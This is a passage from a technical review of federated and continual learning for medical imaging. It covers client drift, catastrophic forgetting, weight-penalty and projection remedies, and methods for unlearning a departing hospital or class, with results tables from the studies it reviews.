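Shorter local training limits the drift, but Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalizable Heterogeneous Federated Cross-Correlation and Instance Similarity Learning* that a client does poorly on its own images if it trains for too few passes, and that too many passes make it forget what the model learned from others.

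### When images differ between hospitals or change over time

Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning*, compared the damage from differences between clients with the damage from changes over time. One dataset had 202,599 photographs of celebrities, divided among 227 clients, and the model had to tell whether each person was smiling. The other had 102 slides of prostate tissue, divided among 10 clients, on which the model outlined the epithelium, the tissue that lines the glands. The researchers altered the photographs with noise, blur and changes of brightness, and the slides with extra brightness or artificial threads, dirt and blood cells. They then ran two experiments and tested the models on unaltered images:

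- **Client drift:** They altered the images of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the clients throughout training.
- **Forgetting:** They trained all clients on unaltered images, then altered everyone's images by a chosen amount and continued training.

| Largest relative loss of performance | Faces | Prostate slides |
|---|---|---|
| Client drift | 3.44% | 11.89% |
| Forgetting | 1.24% | 18.89% |

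The loss from drift grew with the share of altered clients much as the loss from forgetting grew with the strength of the alteration. The correlation between the two losses was 0.97 for faces and 0.94 for slides. Babendererde and colleagues conclude that drift and forgetting are related, but the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because any two steadily rising curves will correlate strongly.

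The drift experiment also measures effects other than drift. Disagreement between altered and unaltered clients should be greatest when the two groups are about equal in size, but the loss grew fastest after two-thirds of the clients had altered images and was largest when all of them did. Much of the loss may come from having few or no unaltered images to learn from.

Moderate amounts of drift and forgetting together did less damage to the face model than either did alone. Performance was 0.64% higher with both than with forgetting alone, and 1.40% higher than with drift alone. The improvement remained when clients replayed old images. Babendererde and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of images helps the model generalise, though they say there is no objective way to test this explanation. The effect is small and was shown only for faces, so hospitals cannot count on it.

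*MedFL-Stress* (2026) isolates the effect of image appearance more cleanly. It divided 314 brain-tumour MRI cases almost equally among four simulated hospitals and altered each hospital's scans in a fixed way, such as by changing brightness and contrast, so the hospitals differed only in how their scans looked. The weakest hospital's Dice score was 4.8 points below the average. But it was only 3.0 points below the weakest hospital's score when one model trained on all the scans together, so the altered appearance would have caused problems even without a federation. The best method gave more weight to hospitals with large errors, which raised the weakest hospital's score to 59.6% without lowering the average. FedProx, which keeps every hospital's copy close to the shared model, did worst, probably because the shared model suited the hospital with the clearest scans and the restriction stopped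 the others from adapting.

A hospital that joins late can do more damage. In *Mitigating Spatio-Temporal Forgetting in Federated Continual Learning with Dynamic-Domain Clients*, He, Wang and Bao (2026) trained a model on everyday images until its accuracy was stable, then added clients whose images had the same labels but a different style. Accuracy on the original clients' images fell sharply. In one run, the average features of the original clients' classes also drifted further than they did without the new clients. The clients were learning new classes at the same time, so consistent labels across clients may protect less when classes are being added.

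He and colleagues reduce forgetting by having the server remove any part of the newcomers' combined update that opposes the original clients' combined update. For example, if the original clients' update is (1, 0) and the newcomers' is (−0.5, 1), the server changes the newcomers' update to (0, 1). This preserved more accuracy on the original images but lowered accuracy on the newcomers' images.

Another approach is to make features agree across hospitals during training. *FedProIn* (2026) treats client drift as differences between hospitals in both a class's features and its prototype, the vector that represents the class. It penalises both differences and reports better results than earlier methods on images of skin lesions and blood cells. These results fit the prediction that overlap helps when labels agree.

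### New diseases in a federation

In *Cross paradigm fusion of federated and continual learning on multilayer perceptron mixer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) added new labels in stages to a simulated federation of three or six clients. The 1,267 training chest X-rays fell into six classes: normal, MERS, SARS, the original COVID-19 virus, its Omicron and Delta variants, and other viral pneumonias. The 2,389 CT images covered four of these classes.

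For each class, Zhou and Wang drew the hospitals' shares of the images at random from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual way to simulate hospitals with unequal data. The parameter α controls how unequal the shares are, and a value near zero gives almost all of a class to one hospital. They used 0.5, which makes the shares moderately unequal.

The experiments covered ten networks and four training methods. The best results came from MLP-Mixer, a network that alternately mixes information across image positions and across the features at each position. The table shows its final accuracy with six clients and, in brackets, its forgetting. BEEF is a method that expands the model at each stage and then merges the old and new parts.

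| Method | X-ray (%) | CT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.6 (58.0) | 48.2 (81.0) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 42.0 (51.2) | 48.6 (77.5) |
| BEEF | 36.9 (52.8) | 49.9 (83.3) |
| Learning without Forgetting | 53.0 (22.4) | 54.3 (23.5) |

Zhou and Wang report that accuracy in their federation barely exceeded 60% even without the sequence of stages. The distilled model came within about 6 or 7 points of that ceiling, so the sequence did not cause most of its errors. On CT, however, Inception V3, an older convolutional network, was more accurate than the distilled model, scoring about 59% with fine-tuning alone.

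They conclude that elastic weight consolidation did worse than fine-tuning, possibly because the clients' data differed. In their tables, it was less accurate in 26 of 40 comparisons, more accurate in 13 and equal in one. Most of the failures came from convolutional networks, and in many of them the model probably gave every image the same label. In eight X-ray tests, accuracy was exactly 16.44%, the score for labelling every image as MERS. In nine CT tests, it was 26.75%, the share of Omicron and Delta images. With the other networks, elastic weight consolidation beat fine-tuning about as often as it lost. The fine-tuning baseline also included a form of distillation, which gave it some protection against forgetting.

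The same kind of penalty worked well in a later chest X-ray study. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) divided CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, among four simulated hospitals. One had more intensive-care patients and another more follow-up scans. The model learned ten findings in three stages, starting with six common ones such as an enlarged heart.

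The researchers averaged the hospitals' estimates of each weight's importance so that all the hospitals protected the same weights. Each hospital also stored up to 20 feature vectors per finding and trained the classifier to keep giving those vectors the same scores. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it.

| Training | AUROC (%) | Forgetting (points) |
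|---|---|---|
| All stages together | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| In stages, no protection | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| Weight penalty | 85.0 | 3.8 |
| Stored feature vectors | 84.3 | 4.1 |
| Both | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| Both, with moderate privacy noise | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Both, with strong privacy noise | 84.6 | 3.0 |

The two forms of protection probably complement each other because the stored vectors pass only through the classifier and cannot stop the earlier layers from changing, whereas the penalty covers every layer. Hospitals add random noise to their updates to hide the influence of any single X-ray, and a moderate amount of this privacy noise reduced performance only slightly. The unprotected model did worst at the hospital with more intensive-care patients, and full protection with moderate noise helped that hospital most, raising its AUROC from 78.6% to 84.5%.

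Several differences could explain why the penalty succeeded here and not in Zhou and Wang's study. Each finding had its own yes-or-no output, so new findings did not compete directly with old ones. The images for all four simulated hospitals came from one real hospital. Local training lasted one pass per round, compared with 32 in Zhou and Wang's study, so the copies had much less time to drift apart.

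Hospitals may also forget at different speeds. In *No One Left Behind*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a federation that must learn to recognise COVID-19. Some hospitals have images of older diseases only, some also have COVID-19 images, and some join during the outbreak with only COVID-19 images. This last group has no old images to replay, so its updates push the shared model towards the new disease.

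Their method gives more weight to classes that the model is forgetting quickly, and it distils the outputs of an earlier shared model into each client's copy. A separate server chooses the earlier model by testing candidates on disguised sample images from the clients. The researchers tested the method in a simulation with everyday photographs, starting with 30 clients and adding 10 at each stage. After ten stages and 100 classes, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 36.7% for a federated version of iCaRL, the replay method described earlier. Removing distillation reduced average accuracy over the stages the most, from 73.5% to 56.4%.

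This method requires each client to store old images, which hospitals may not be allowed to do. *Federated Class Incremental Learning* (2026) replaces them with artificial feature vectors. Another method, *FedGTEA* (2025), reduced forgetting to 4.5% on one sequence of general image benchmarks, but its accuracy was only 37.1%, the highest of any method tested.

### Protecting weights that other hospitals need

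The oldest of the main remedies, FedCurv, adapts elastic weight consolidation to hospitals that train at the same time. Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, have each client minimise

own loss + λ × Σⱼ Σᵢ Fⱼᵢ × (θᵢ − θⱼᵢ)²

where j runs over the other clients and i over the weights. θⱼᵢ is the value of weight i at client j after the previous round, and Fⱼᵢ is its importance there. Suppose hospital A needs a weight to be 2 and hospital B needs it to be 0, but the weight is three times as important to A. Plain averaging gives 1. If the importances describe the two losses accurately and λ has the right value, the penalty leads both hospitals to (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/4 = 1.5. The server needs to send out only sums over all clients, so no hospital sees another's values.

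Shoham and colleagues divided handwritten digits among 96 simulated devices, most of which had only one or two different digits. With 50 local passes per round, FedCurv reached 90% accuracy in 9 rounds, compared with 30 for plain averaging and 22 for FedProx. It reached 95% in 38 rounds, compared with 76 for plain averaging and 140 for FedProx. FedProx restrains every weight equally, which helped early in training but later prevented necessary changes. With only 10 local passes, FedCurv's advantage at 95% almost disappeared (99 rounds against 106), as one would expect if FedCurv works by limiting drift.

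Song and colleagues adapted the same idea to serial transfer. Each client adds its estimates of weight importance to a running total, which limits how much later clients can change important weights. At the start of each new cycle, the method multiplies the total by a number below 1, because the model will revisit the same hospitals and old estimates become outdated. If the number is 0.5, an importance of 4 counts as 2 in the next cycle and 1 in the one after that.

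The researchers tested this on more than 10,000 images of seven skin diseases, divided among four simulated clients. The table gives the average accuracy, with each disease weighted equally.

| Accuracy (%) | Very unequal (α = 0.1) | Moderately unequal (α = 1) | Nearly equal (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 39.3 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Serial transfer | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Serial transfer with penalty | 45.7 | 56.4 | 54.8 |

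Serial transfer lost the most accuracy when the clients had very different diseases, as expected from the two-hospital example. These figures are each method's best test score in 150 rounds. They overstate the performance of a model whose accuracy swings from one hospital to the next, because a hospital would have to use the model as it stood when training stopped.

The penalty also made longer local training worthwhile. On very unequally divided digits, plain serial transfer took 37 cycles to reach 75% accuracy with one local pass and 50 cycles with four. Adding the penalty reduced these to 6 and 3 cycles, respectively. The penalty's strength still needed tuning. On everyday photographs, a weak penalty left large swings in accuracy, and a very strong one removed the swings but lowered the final accuracy.

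### Protecting directions in feature space

The projection methods described earlier keep new updates away from the feature directions of old data. Applying them separately at each hospital can backfire, because each hospital knows only the directions its own images use. Bakman, Ezzeldin and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Orthogonal Training*, move the projection to the server:

1. At the end of each stage, every client multiplies its images' feature vectors by random numbers and adds up the results for each layer.
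2. The server adds the clients' totals and finds the main directions in the sum. The result does not depend on how the images are divided among the clients.
3. In later stages, the clients train normally. The server averages their updates and subtracts the part that lies along the stored directions.

The researchers compared this method with plain averaging and with projection at each client, using everyday photographs. In the unequal version of the test, most clients had images from at most two classes per stage.

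| Accuracy, with forgetting in brackets (%) | 100 classes in 10 stages | 100 classes in 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.6 (10.5) | 41.0 (32.9) |
| Projection at each client | 34.2 (34.6) | 29.6 (40.7) |
| Projection at the server | 66.3 (0.6) | 62.1 (0.2) |

Projection at each client was worse than no protection, while projection at the server almost eliminated forgetting. These results support the overlap account and show that a federation has to protect the directions used by all the hospitals' old images together. The tests were easier than learning a growing list of diseases, because the model always knew which stage an image came from. By the end of one benchmark, the protected directions also filled about 90% of the layers' feature space.

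### Synthetic images and real hospital splits

Stored images have limited value in a federation because, as *Using Class and Domain Information to Address Domain Shift in Federated Learning* notes, clients cannot share them. One hospital therefore cannot use another's images to preserve what the model learned there. In Arya and colleagues' method, FedImpres, the server creates synthetic images that it can share. After each averaging step, it adjusts the pixels of a small set of images until the shared model classifies them confidently. Training the classifier on these images must also hardly change it, so that they reflect what the model has already learned. The hospitals then train on these images together with their own.

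Arya and colleagues tested this in two federations. For BloodMNIST, they divided images of eight types of blood cell among eight clients using a Dirichlet distribution, with concentration parameters so low that most clients had only a few types. The retina data, used for recognising glaucoma, came from four real sites with different equipment and patients. One site supplied unlabelled images as starting points for the synthetic ones, and the other three formed the federation. The table gives accuracy with five local passes per round. VHL is an earlier method that shares artificial images made by an untrained generator.

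| Accuracy (%) | Blood cells, α = 0.01 | Blood cells, α = 0.005 | Retina, real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 83.1 | 39.0 | 55.7 |
| FedProx | 82.8 | 35.1 | 68.2 |
| FedCurv | 68.5 | 26.2 | 79.9 |
| VHL | 84.9 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| FedImpres, starting from noise | 83.9 | 52.6 | 78.1 |
| FedImpres, starting from medical images | 94.2 | 70.2 | 80.6 |

FedImpres did best on blood cells when it started from real medical images, a random 10% of the same dataset. A real federation might not have unlabelled images that match its own so closely. When it started from noise, it barely improved on plain averaging in the less extreme split. At the real sites, it did no better than VHL, whose images contain nothing the model has learned. Much of the benefit there may come from giving all the hospitals some of the same images, whatever those images show.

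FedCurv scored 14.6 points below plain averaging in the milder blood-cell split but 24.2 points above it at the real retina sites. The way the data were divided may explain this difference, which fits the two-hospital example. All the retina sites had the same two labels, so one set of weights could suit them all, and the penalty helped them reach it. Each blood-cell client had only a few of the labels and learned to favour those, so keeping its weights close to the other clients' may have blocked the learning it needed. The datasets also differ in size, number of labels and type of image, so the comparison does not prove that the division of labels caused the reversal.

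Most of the medical evidence comes from artificial splits. Zhou and Wang, as well as Song and colleagues, used Dirichlet splits, and the benchmark *Lethe* uses them to test removing a hospital afterwards. Such splits usually leave the scanner and patient population unchanged, and they can give a hospital almost no cases of some common diseases. They therefore probably exaggerate the conflict between labels and miss differences in image appearance. *MedFL-Stress* has the opposite limitation, because its images differ in appearance between hospitals but the mix of patients is nearly the same.

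Real hospitals differ in both ways at once, so the retina results are the most relevant to practice, although they come from only three training sites and two labels. The retina experiments also did not include a model trained on all the images together, so they do not show how much of the remaining error comes from dividing the data. Neither these federated experiments nor the studies of models updated hospital by hospital compared feature overlap before training with the later loss.

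## Trials of removing a hospital or a class from a medical model

Retraining a shared model without a departing hospital's images requires every remaining hospital to repeat the whole training process. Medical researchers have therefore tested methods that take less work. Shen and colleagues based their claim that feature overlap causes collateral loss on one of these trials.

### Federated client unlearning

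Deng, Luo and Chen (2024), in *Enable the Right to be Forgotten with Federated Client Unlearning*, introduced federated client unlearning (FCU), which they describe as the first removal method for medical federations. It compares the trained model with a degraded one, which has the same structure but has learned only from everyday photographs. The method has three stages:

1. The departing hospital runs its images through the trained model, the degraded model and the copy it is editing. Training moves the copy's feature vectors towards the degraded model's and away from the trained model's.
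2. Every 10 training steps, the method restores part of the trained model. It arranges each layer's weights in a grid, like the pixels of a picture, and uses a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns (low frequencies) from fine ones (high frequencies). It then resets the strength of the coarse patterns to its value in the trained model.
3. After 100 steps, the hospital sends the edited model to the server, and the remaining hospitals train it for 10 rounds.

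The training objective in the first stage is

−log [exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))]

where a is the cosine similarity between the copy's features and the degraded model's, b is the similarity to the trained model's, and τ is 0.5. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.9, the loss is 1.62. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.22.

This objective targets more forgetting than retraining would cause. A retrained model would still have learned about the disease from the other hospitals' images, whereas the degraded model was never trained on medical images. Deng and colleagues tested FCU on CT slices of brain haemorrhage and photographs of skin lesions, each divided among five simulated hospitals. Before the final repair stage, the edited model misclassified 42.6% of the departing hospital's skin images, compared with 35.4% for the retrained reference. The repair stage lowered the edited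 model's error rate to 34.5%.

Deng and colleagues keep the coarse weight patterns because earlier work suggested that they hold knowledge common to all clients. However, the order of a layer's channels is arbitrary, and reordering them changes which patterns count as coarse without changing what the network computes. In the experiments, keeping the coarse patterns mainly saved time. Removal on the skin images took 156 seconds with them kept and 1,579 seconds otherwise, but keeping them raised the error on retained images from 6.7% to 8.2%.

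### Blending forgotten and retained images

Shen and colleagues argue that FCU leaves gaps because it trains only on the forgotten images. In their account, pushing those images away from their old features tears apart the features of similar retained images, while a weaker push leaves traces of the forgotten data near the boundary between the two sets. They therefore add blended images to the first stage, using mixup as Peng and colleagues did. The forgotten image's share of each blend, λ, determines what the model should do with it:

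- If λ is 0.5 or less, the retained image dominates. Training pulls the blend's features towards the trained model's, which anchors existing knowledge.
- If λ is more than 0.5, the forgotten image dominates. Training pulls the features towards the degraded model's, which erases knowledge.

For example, the model should treat a blend with λ = 0.3 as it did before the removal, and one with λ = 0.8 as if it had never trained on medical images. The switch is abrupt, so blends with λ = 0.49 and λ = 0.51 look almost the same but train the model toward opposite behaviors.

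Such cases are uncommon because Shen and colleagues draw λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. In about two-thirds of the blends, one of the two images contributes at least 90%. The model therefore trains mostly on barely blended images, although the method's rationale concerns the region between the two originals.

Unlike FCU, the method also gives the departing hospital retained images from other hospitals. Those images might protect the model even without blending, but none of the experiments used them unblended. Sharing them would also defeat the purpose of a federation. Shen and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use similar images of its own instead, but a hospital that withdraws completely has no retained images.

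### Do the results support the overlap claim?

The table compares the main methods. Projected gradient ascent raises the error on the forget set while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of a reference model. MoDe trains the model on labels from a degraded model with random starting weights, then repairs it.

| Error (%) | Haemorrhage: forget set | Haemorrhage: retain set | Haemorrhage: test set | Skin: forget set | Skin: retain set | Skin: test set |
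|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.59 | 8.44 | 13.15 | 29.95 | 9.66 | 20.01 |
| Retrained reference | 12.28 | 10.60 | 14.48 | 35.37 | 5.40 | 18.47 |
| Projected gradient ascent | 20.25 | 20.43 | 21.04 | 48.28 | 17.51 | 24.91 |
| MoDe | 18.34 | 14.59 | 19.12 | 50.84 | 16.55 | 26.96 |
| FCU | 11.37 | 8.11 | 13.60 | 34.45 | 8.22 | 18.33 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 12.40 | 8.52 | 14.70 | 38.23 | 11.62 | 20.96 |

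On the haemorrhage dataset, the new method's error on the forget set (12.40%) was the closest to the reference's (12.28%). FCU had higher test accuracy (86.4% against 85.3%), but the new method was closer to the reference's 85.5%. The new method's error on retained images was almost the same as the original model's and lower than the reference's. It therefore caused no real collateral loss on this dataset that feature overlap could explain.

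On skin lesions, the new method did more damage than FCU. Its error on retained images was 11.62%, compared with 8.22% for FCU and 5.40% for retraining. Shen and colleagues describe the skin dataset as highly entangled and the haemorrhage dataset as having a cleaner boundary. If they are right, their method for handling overlap did worse on the dataset with more overlap. They report that stronger blending suited the skin images better, but test accuracy was still only 79.6%, compared with 81.7% for FCU.

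The advantage on haemorrhage also depends on the blending settings. When the researchers changed how often they blended images, the error on the forget set varied between 12.4% and 12.8%, so the difference of 0.12 points from the reference was the best of several settings. With much stronger blending, the error fell to 9.9%, meaning the model had forgotten too little. The figures for every other method exactly match those that Deng and colleagues published in 2024, so differences between the two studies' training runs may account for some of the gap between FCU and the new method.

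Shen and colleagues also use overlap to explain the large accuracy losses under MoDe and gradient ascent. On haemorrhage, gradient ascent left almost the same error on forgotten, retained and test images, so it damaged the model as a whole. This could happen because all the images share features, or because the method changed the weights so much that it destroyed what the model had learned. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether the retained images most like the forgotten ones lose the most accuracy, as Cheng and colleagues did with kinds of fish. Shen and colleagues report only averages. They do not measure overlap, for example with the Entanglement Score, or vary it as Wybitul and colleagues did with language models, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the overlap explanation.

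### Removing a hospital whose data others cover

*Lethe*, a benchmark by Chen and Shu, tests twelve removal methods on sixteen datasets covering eight kinds of task: classification, segmentation, removing noise from CT scans, classifying three-dimensional scans, converting one type of MRI into another, aligning scans, locating lesions and answering questions about images. After each removal, the remaining hospitals train the model for five more rounds.

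For many of these tasks, removing a hospital hardly changes the model's performance on that hospital's images. The table compares the original model with a reference model retrained without the hospital, both tested on that hospital's data.

| Task and measure | Original model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps, first dataset (Dice, %) | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| Outlining polyps, second dataset (Dice, %) | 70.0 | 69.7 |
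| Outlining skin lesions (Dice, %) | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Removing noise from CT scans (decibels) | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Questions about pathology images (accuracy, %) | 50 | 51 |
| Questions about radiology images (accuracy, %) | 49 | 24 |

Feature overlap can explain why removing a hospital makes so little difference. If other hospitals' images have similar features and the same labels, a model retrained without the departing hospital learns the same things from them, so a removal method should change almost nothing. But a method that tries to make the model fail on the departing hospital's images has to alter features that the model also uses for the retained images.

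The earlier example of two tasks in a plane shows how large this difference can be. If the forgotten and retained directions are 10° apart, retraining lowers the output for the forgotten example from 1 to only 0.985. Matching that output would cause almost no error on the retained example, while lowering it to zero would cause a squared error of 0.97 there. This explanation fits the benchmark, although Chen and Shu did not measure overlap.

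The result also depends on how evenly the diseases are distributed among hospitals. In the blood-cell experiment described in the first section, the retrained model was about 20 points less accurate on the departing hospital's images than on the retained images when the simulated hospitals had very different cells. The gap was about 2 points (70.4% against 72.2%) when the cells were more evenly divided.

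Removing a hospital can also be easy because the model never learned its data. On colon tissue, the original model classified only 5.4% of the removed hospital's images correctly, and retraining lowered this to 2.3%. Chen and Shu say that other hospitals covered the missing classes, but effective coverage should have produced much higher accuracy.

Crude methods still did severe damage on some of these easy requests. After gradient ascent removed one hospital's blood-cell images, accuracy on the retained images was 7.3%, compared with 60.4% for the reference. The score was identical in all three runs, which suggests the model gave every image the same label. Another method, NoT, reverses the sign of all the weights in the first layer and relies on further training to repair the damage. It lowered the quality of cleaned CT scans by almost 8 decibels, which means the squared error was about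 six times as large.

Gradient ascent did not harm performance on retained images when the model outlined polyps in the first dataset. The Dice score was 64.8%, against 64.7% for the reference. Across the segmentation datasets, the weights it produced were about as far from the reference's as the original model's were, so it had probably changed the model very little. A method that hardly changes the model can leave performance on retained images intact even when overlap is heavy.

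### Removing a class

Removing a class takes away every hospital's images of it, so no other hospital can make up for the loss. The methods differed more clearly on these class-removal requests. The table shows accuracy on the remaining classes.

| Accuracy (%) | Blood cells | Abdominal organs | Colon tissue | Retinal scans | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 64.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 63.6 |
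| Pruning | 65.0 | 71.9 | 57.9 | 51.4 | 62.1 |
| FedQUIT | 64.9 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| FedCARE | 27.3 | 8.5 | 18.7 | 51.1 | 13.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 14.4 |

Pruning scores each feature by how specifically it responds to the unwanted class, deletes the highest-scoring 10% and then fine-tunes the model. Its success fits the overlap account, because it removes the features that other classes use least. FedQUIT distils from a copy of the model with the output for the correct label suppressed. However, neither method uses gradient ascent to maximise error, so avoiding gradient ascent may matter more than choosing the right features.

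FedCARE uses gradient ascent but adjusts each step to avoid raising the error on reference data. Performance on the retained classes still collapsed in four of the five datasets. Adjusting each step evidently did not guarantee that the model would still work after many steps.

When Chen and Shu retrained the models on the removed blood-cell class, the models could recognise it again after only three passes through the images. In some models, the features of the forgotten images still formed a cluster after removal, even though the classifier no longer used the label.

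A model can relearn a removed class quickly even if the removal worked. The retrained reference, which had never seen the class, also learned it quickly because the features it had learned from other cells were good enough to separate the new ones. A model that relearns no faster than the reference may therefore have kept nothing it should have lost.

Chen and Shu also tested removing a hospital that was the only one with images of a particular class. On blood cells, FedCARE's accuracy on retained images fell to 38.8%, compared with 67.4% for the reference. Six other methods stayed between 65.6% and 70.1%. Chen and Shu recommend first estimating how hard a removal request is, then using a faster method for easy requests and full retraining for hard ones. Most methods were 15 to 100 times faster than retraining, but FedEraser, which recalculates stored updates from earlier rounds, saved little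 or no time.

### Checking for traces of the removed data

Accuracy alone cannot show that a removal worked, because a model retrained without a hospital's scans may be as accurate on them as the original model. A method that changes nothing would then match the retrained model's accuracy. Researchers therefore also use membership tests, which estimate whether an image was in the training data. These tests rely on models' tendency to be more confident about images they were trained on. A careful test compares the model's confidence in an image with that of reference models trained with and without it. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing.

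On the first polyp dataset, gradient ascent matched the reference's Dice score, but the membership test scored 0.77, so the model still retained clear traces of the departing hospital's images. Chen and Shu conclude that on tasks like this one, these traces are the main thing left to remove.

The evidence of traces was weaker for blood cells. Scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, although a score below 0.5 can also reveal information if the model treats forgotten images as unusually unfamiliar. A stronger version of the test, which allowed false alarms on only 1% of unseen images, identified no more than 2% of the forgotten ones.

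Researchers also check removal by adding a small mark to some of the departing hospital's images and giving those images a false label, so that the model learns to link the mark to the label. After removal, the mark should no longer trigger the false label. This is easy to verify, but the removal task is unusual because no other hospital's images have that mark.

Ong and Chan, in *Maverick*, a 2025 method, used planted marks to test removal by the departing hospital alone, with no repair by the others. The method makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the forgotten images. It adds random noise to an image and calculates

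sensitivity = change in the model's outputs / size of the noise

If noise of size 2 changes the outputs from (2, 0) to (1.4, 0.8), the outputs have moved a distance of 1, so the sensitivity is 1/2, or 0.5. Training lowers the average sensitivity over ten noisy versions of each image.

Ong and Chan divided images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells evenly among ten simulated hospitals. After they removed one hospital, accuracy on the marked images fell from more than 90% to below 1%, while accuracy on retained images fell by 2 to 3 points. The success rate of a membership attack on colon tissue fell from 93.5% to 11.0%, close to the 8.6% for the retrained reference. When they removed a class without dividing by the size of the noise, accuracy on the retained images fell below 10%. They attribute this drop to the lack of a limit on the changes.

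The reference model scored 0% on the forget set in every test. This is the right target for planted marks, because a model can learn the false label only from the marked images. It makes sense for class removal only if no other hospital kept images of that class.

Traces of removed data can also return during later training. Cai and Zhang tested this in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026), using marks planted on brain images used to classify dementia. Immediately after projected gradient ascent, the mark triggered the false label in 35.5% of cases, close to the reference's 30.3%. After the remaining hospitals trained the model for ten more rounds, the rate was 90.7%. They argue that gradient ascent had hidden the learned features without removing them.

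Their own method adds a step in which the server trains the model to give the same prediction for an image and an altered version of it. The rate stayed at 28.3% with this step, compared with about 90% without it. FedEraser and a method that avoids conflicting gradients also kept the mark from returning. Accuracy on ordinary retained images was 83.9%, compared with 75.1% for the retrained model. But the retrained model had gained 10 points in those ten rounds, so it may not have finished learning.

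### When forced errors replace forgetting

Some medical trials aim to make the model fail on the removed data instead of matching a retrained model. Nahass, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* to remove the influence of one retinal camera, as a hospital might when it withdraws a device. Their method finds the nearest wrong label for each forgotten image and trains the model to predict that label. They tested the models on new photographs in three disease categories.

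| Accuracy (%) | Removed camera | Other cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 55 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning on the other cameras | 81 | 65 |
| SCRUB | 82 | 70 |
| Nahass and colleagues' method | 10 | 51 |

The retrained model could still classify many of the removed camera's images correctly, because other cameras had photographed the same diseases. Forcing accuracy on the removed camera's images down to 10% lowered accuracy on the other cameras' images by 20 points. Random guessing among three categories would be right about a third of the time, so the model had learned to misclassify the removed camera's images. This might be acceptable if nobody will use the camera again, but it would be dangerous if another clinic still uses it.

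Datta and Alam (2025), in *Erase to Retain*, set a similar goal for segmentation. They trained small adapters to label a random 10% of a set of skin-lesion photographs as healthy background. The Dice score on the forgotten images fell from 93% to 63%, but it also fell by 16 points on retained images and by 12 on unseen ones. Because the forgotten photographs were a random sample, a model retrained without them would probably have outlined them about as well as any unseen photograph. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing more than necessary. The original weights also remain in place, so taking out the adapters restores the old model.

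### Why training length matters in three-dimensional segmentation

Singh, Singh and Arora (2026), in *To forget is to preserve*, compared six removal strategies on a network that separates the brain from its surroundings in MRI scans. They had scans of ten people and removed two of them:

- **Gradient ascent** raises the error on the forgotten scans while training normally on the others.
- **Noisy labels** gives every point of the forgotten scans a new random label in each pass.
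- **Random encoder** replaces the forgotten scans' features with noise before the part of the network that draws the outline.
- **Learn others** trains the forgotten scans' features to match the average of the retained ones.
- **Learn noise** trains those features to match random noise.
- **Fixed decoder** freezes the part that draws the outline and pushes the forgotten scans' outputs away from the original ones.

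The table shows Dice scores after 20 and 50 passes through the data.

| Dice (%) | Retained, 20 passes | Forgotten, 20 passes | Retained, 50 passes | Forgotten, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 86.0 | 74.5 | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| Noisy labels | 71.8 | 14.9 | 75.8 | 6.1 |
| Random encoder | 85.3 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 77.4 |
| Learn others | 12.9 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Learn noise | 17.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
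| Fixed decoder | 59.3 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 68.7 |

Before removal, the model scored 90.5% on the scans to be retained and 92.3% on those to be forgotten. Gradient ascent looked fairly safe after 20 passes but had ruined the model after 50. It has no natural stopping point because the error on the forgotten scans can always grow. The fixed-decoder strategy has the same problem because it rewards any increase in the distance from the old outputs. After 50 passes with that strategy, the model did better on the forgotten scans than on the retained ones.

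When two possible labels are assigned at random, the model does best by giving each a probability of 50%, and further training on the forgotten scans can't improve on that. Training on the retained scans can then repair some of the damage, which would explain why the score on those scans rose between 20 and 50 passes. The two strategies that retrain the features towards an average or noise had already collapsed by 20 passes. Singh and colleagues suggest that these changes were too aggressive at the learning rate they used.

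Singh and colleagues rate the noisy-label strategy as the best because it produced the largest performance gap between retained and forgotten scans. But a model never trained on the two forgotten people's scans would probably outline their brains about as well as anyone else's, and the study includes no model retrained without them for comparison. To succeed on eight brains and fail on two, the network has to distinguish those two people from the rest. Membership tests are designed to detect that kind of trace, but the study leaves them to future work.
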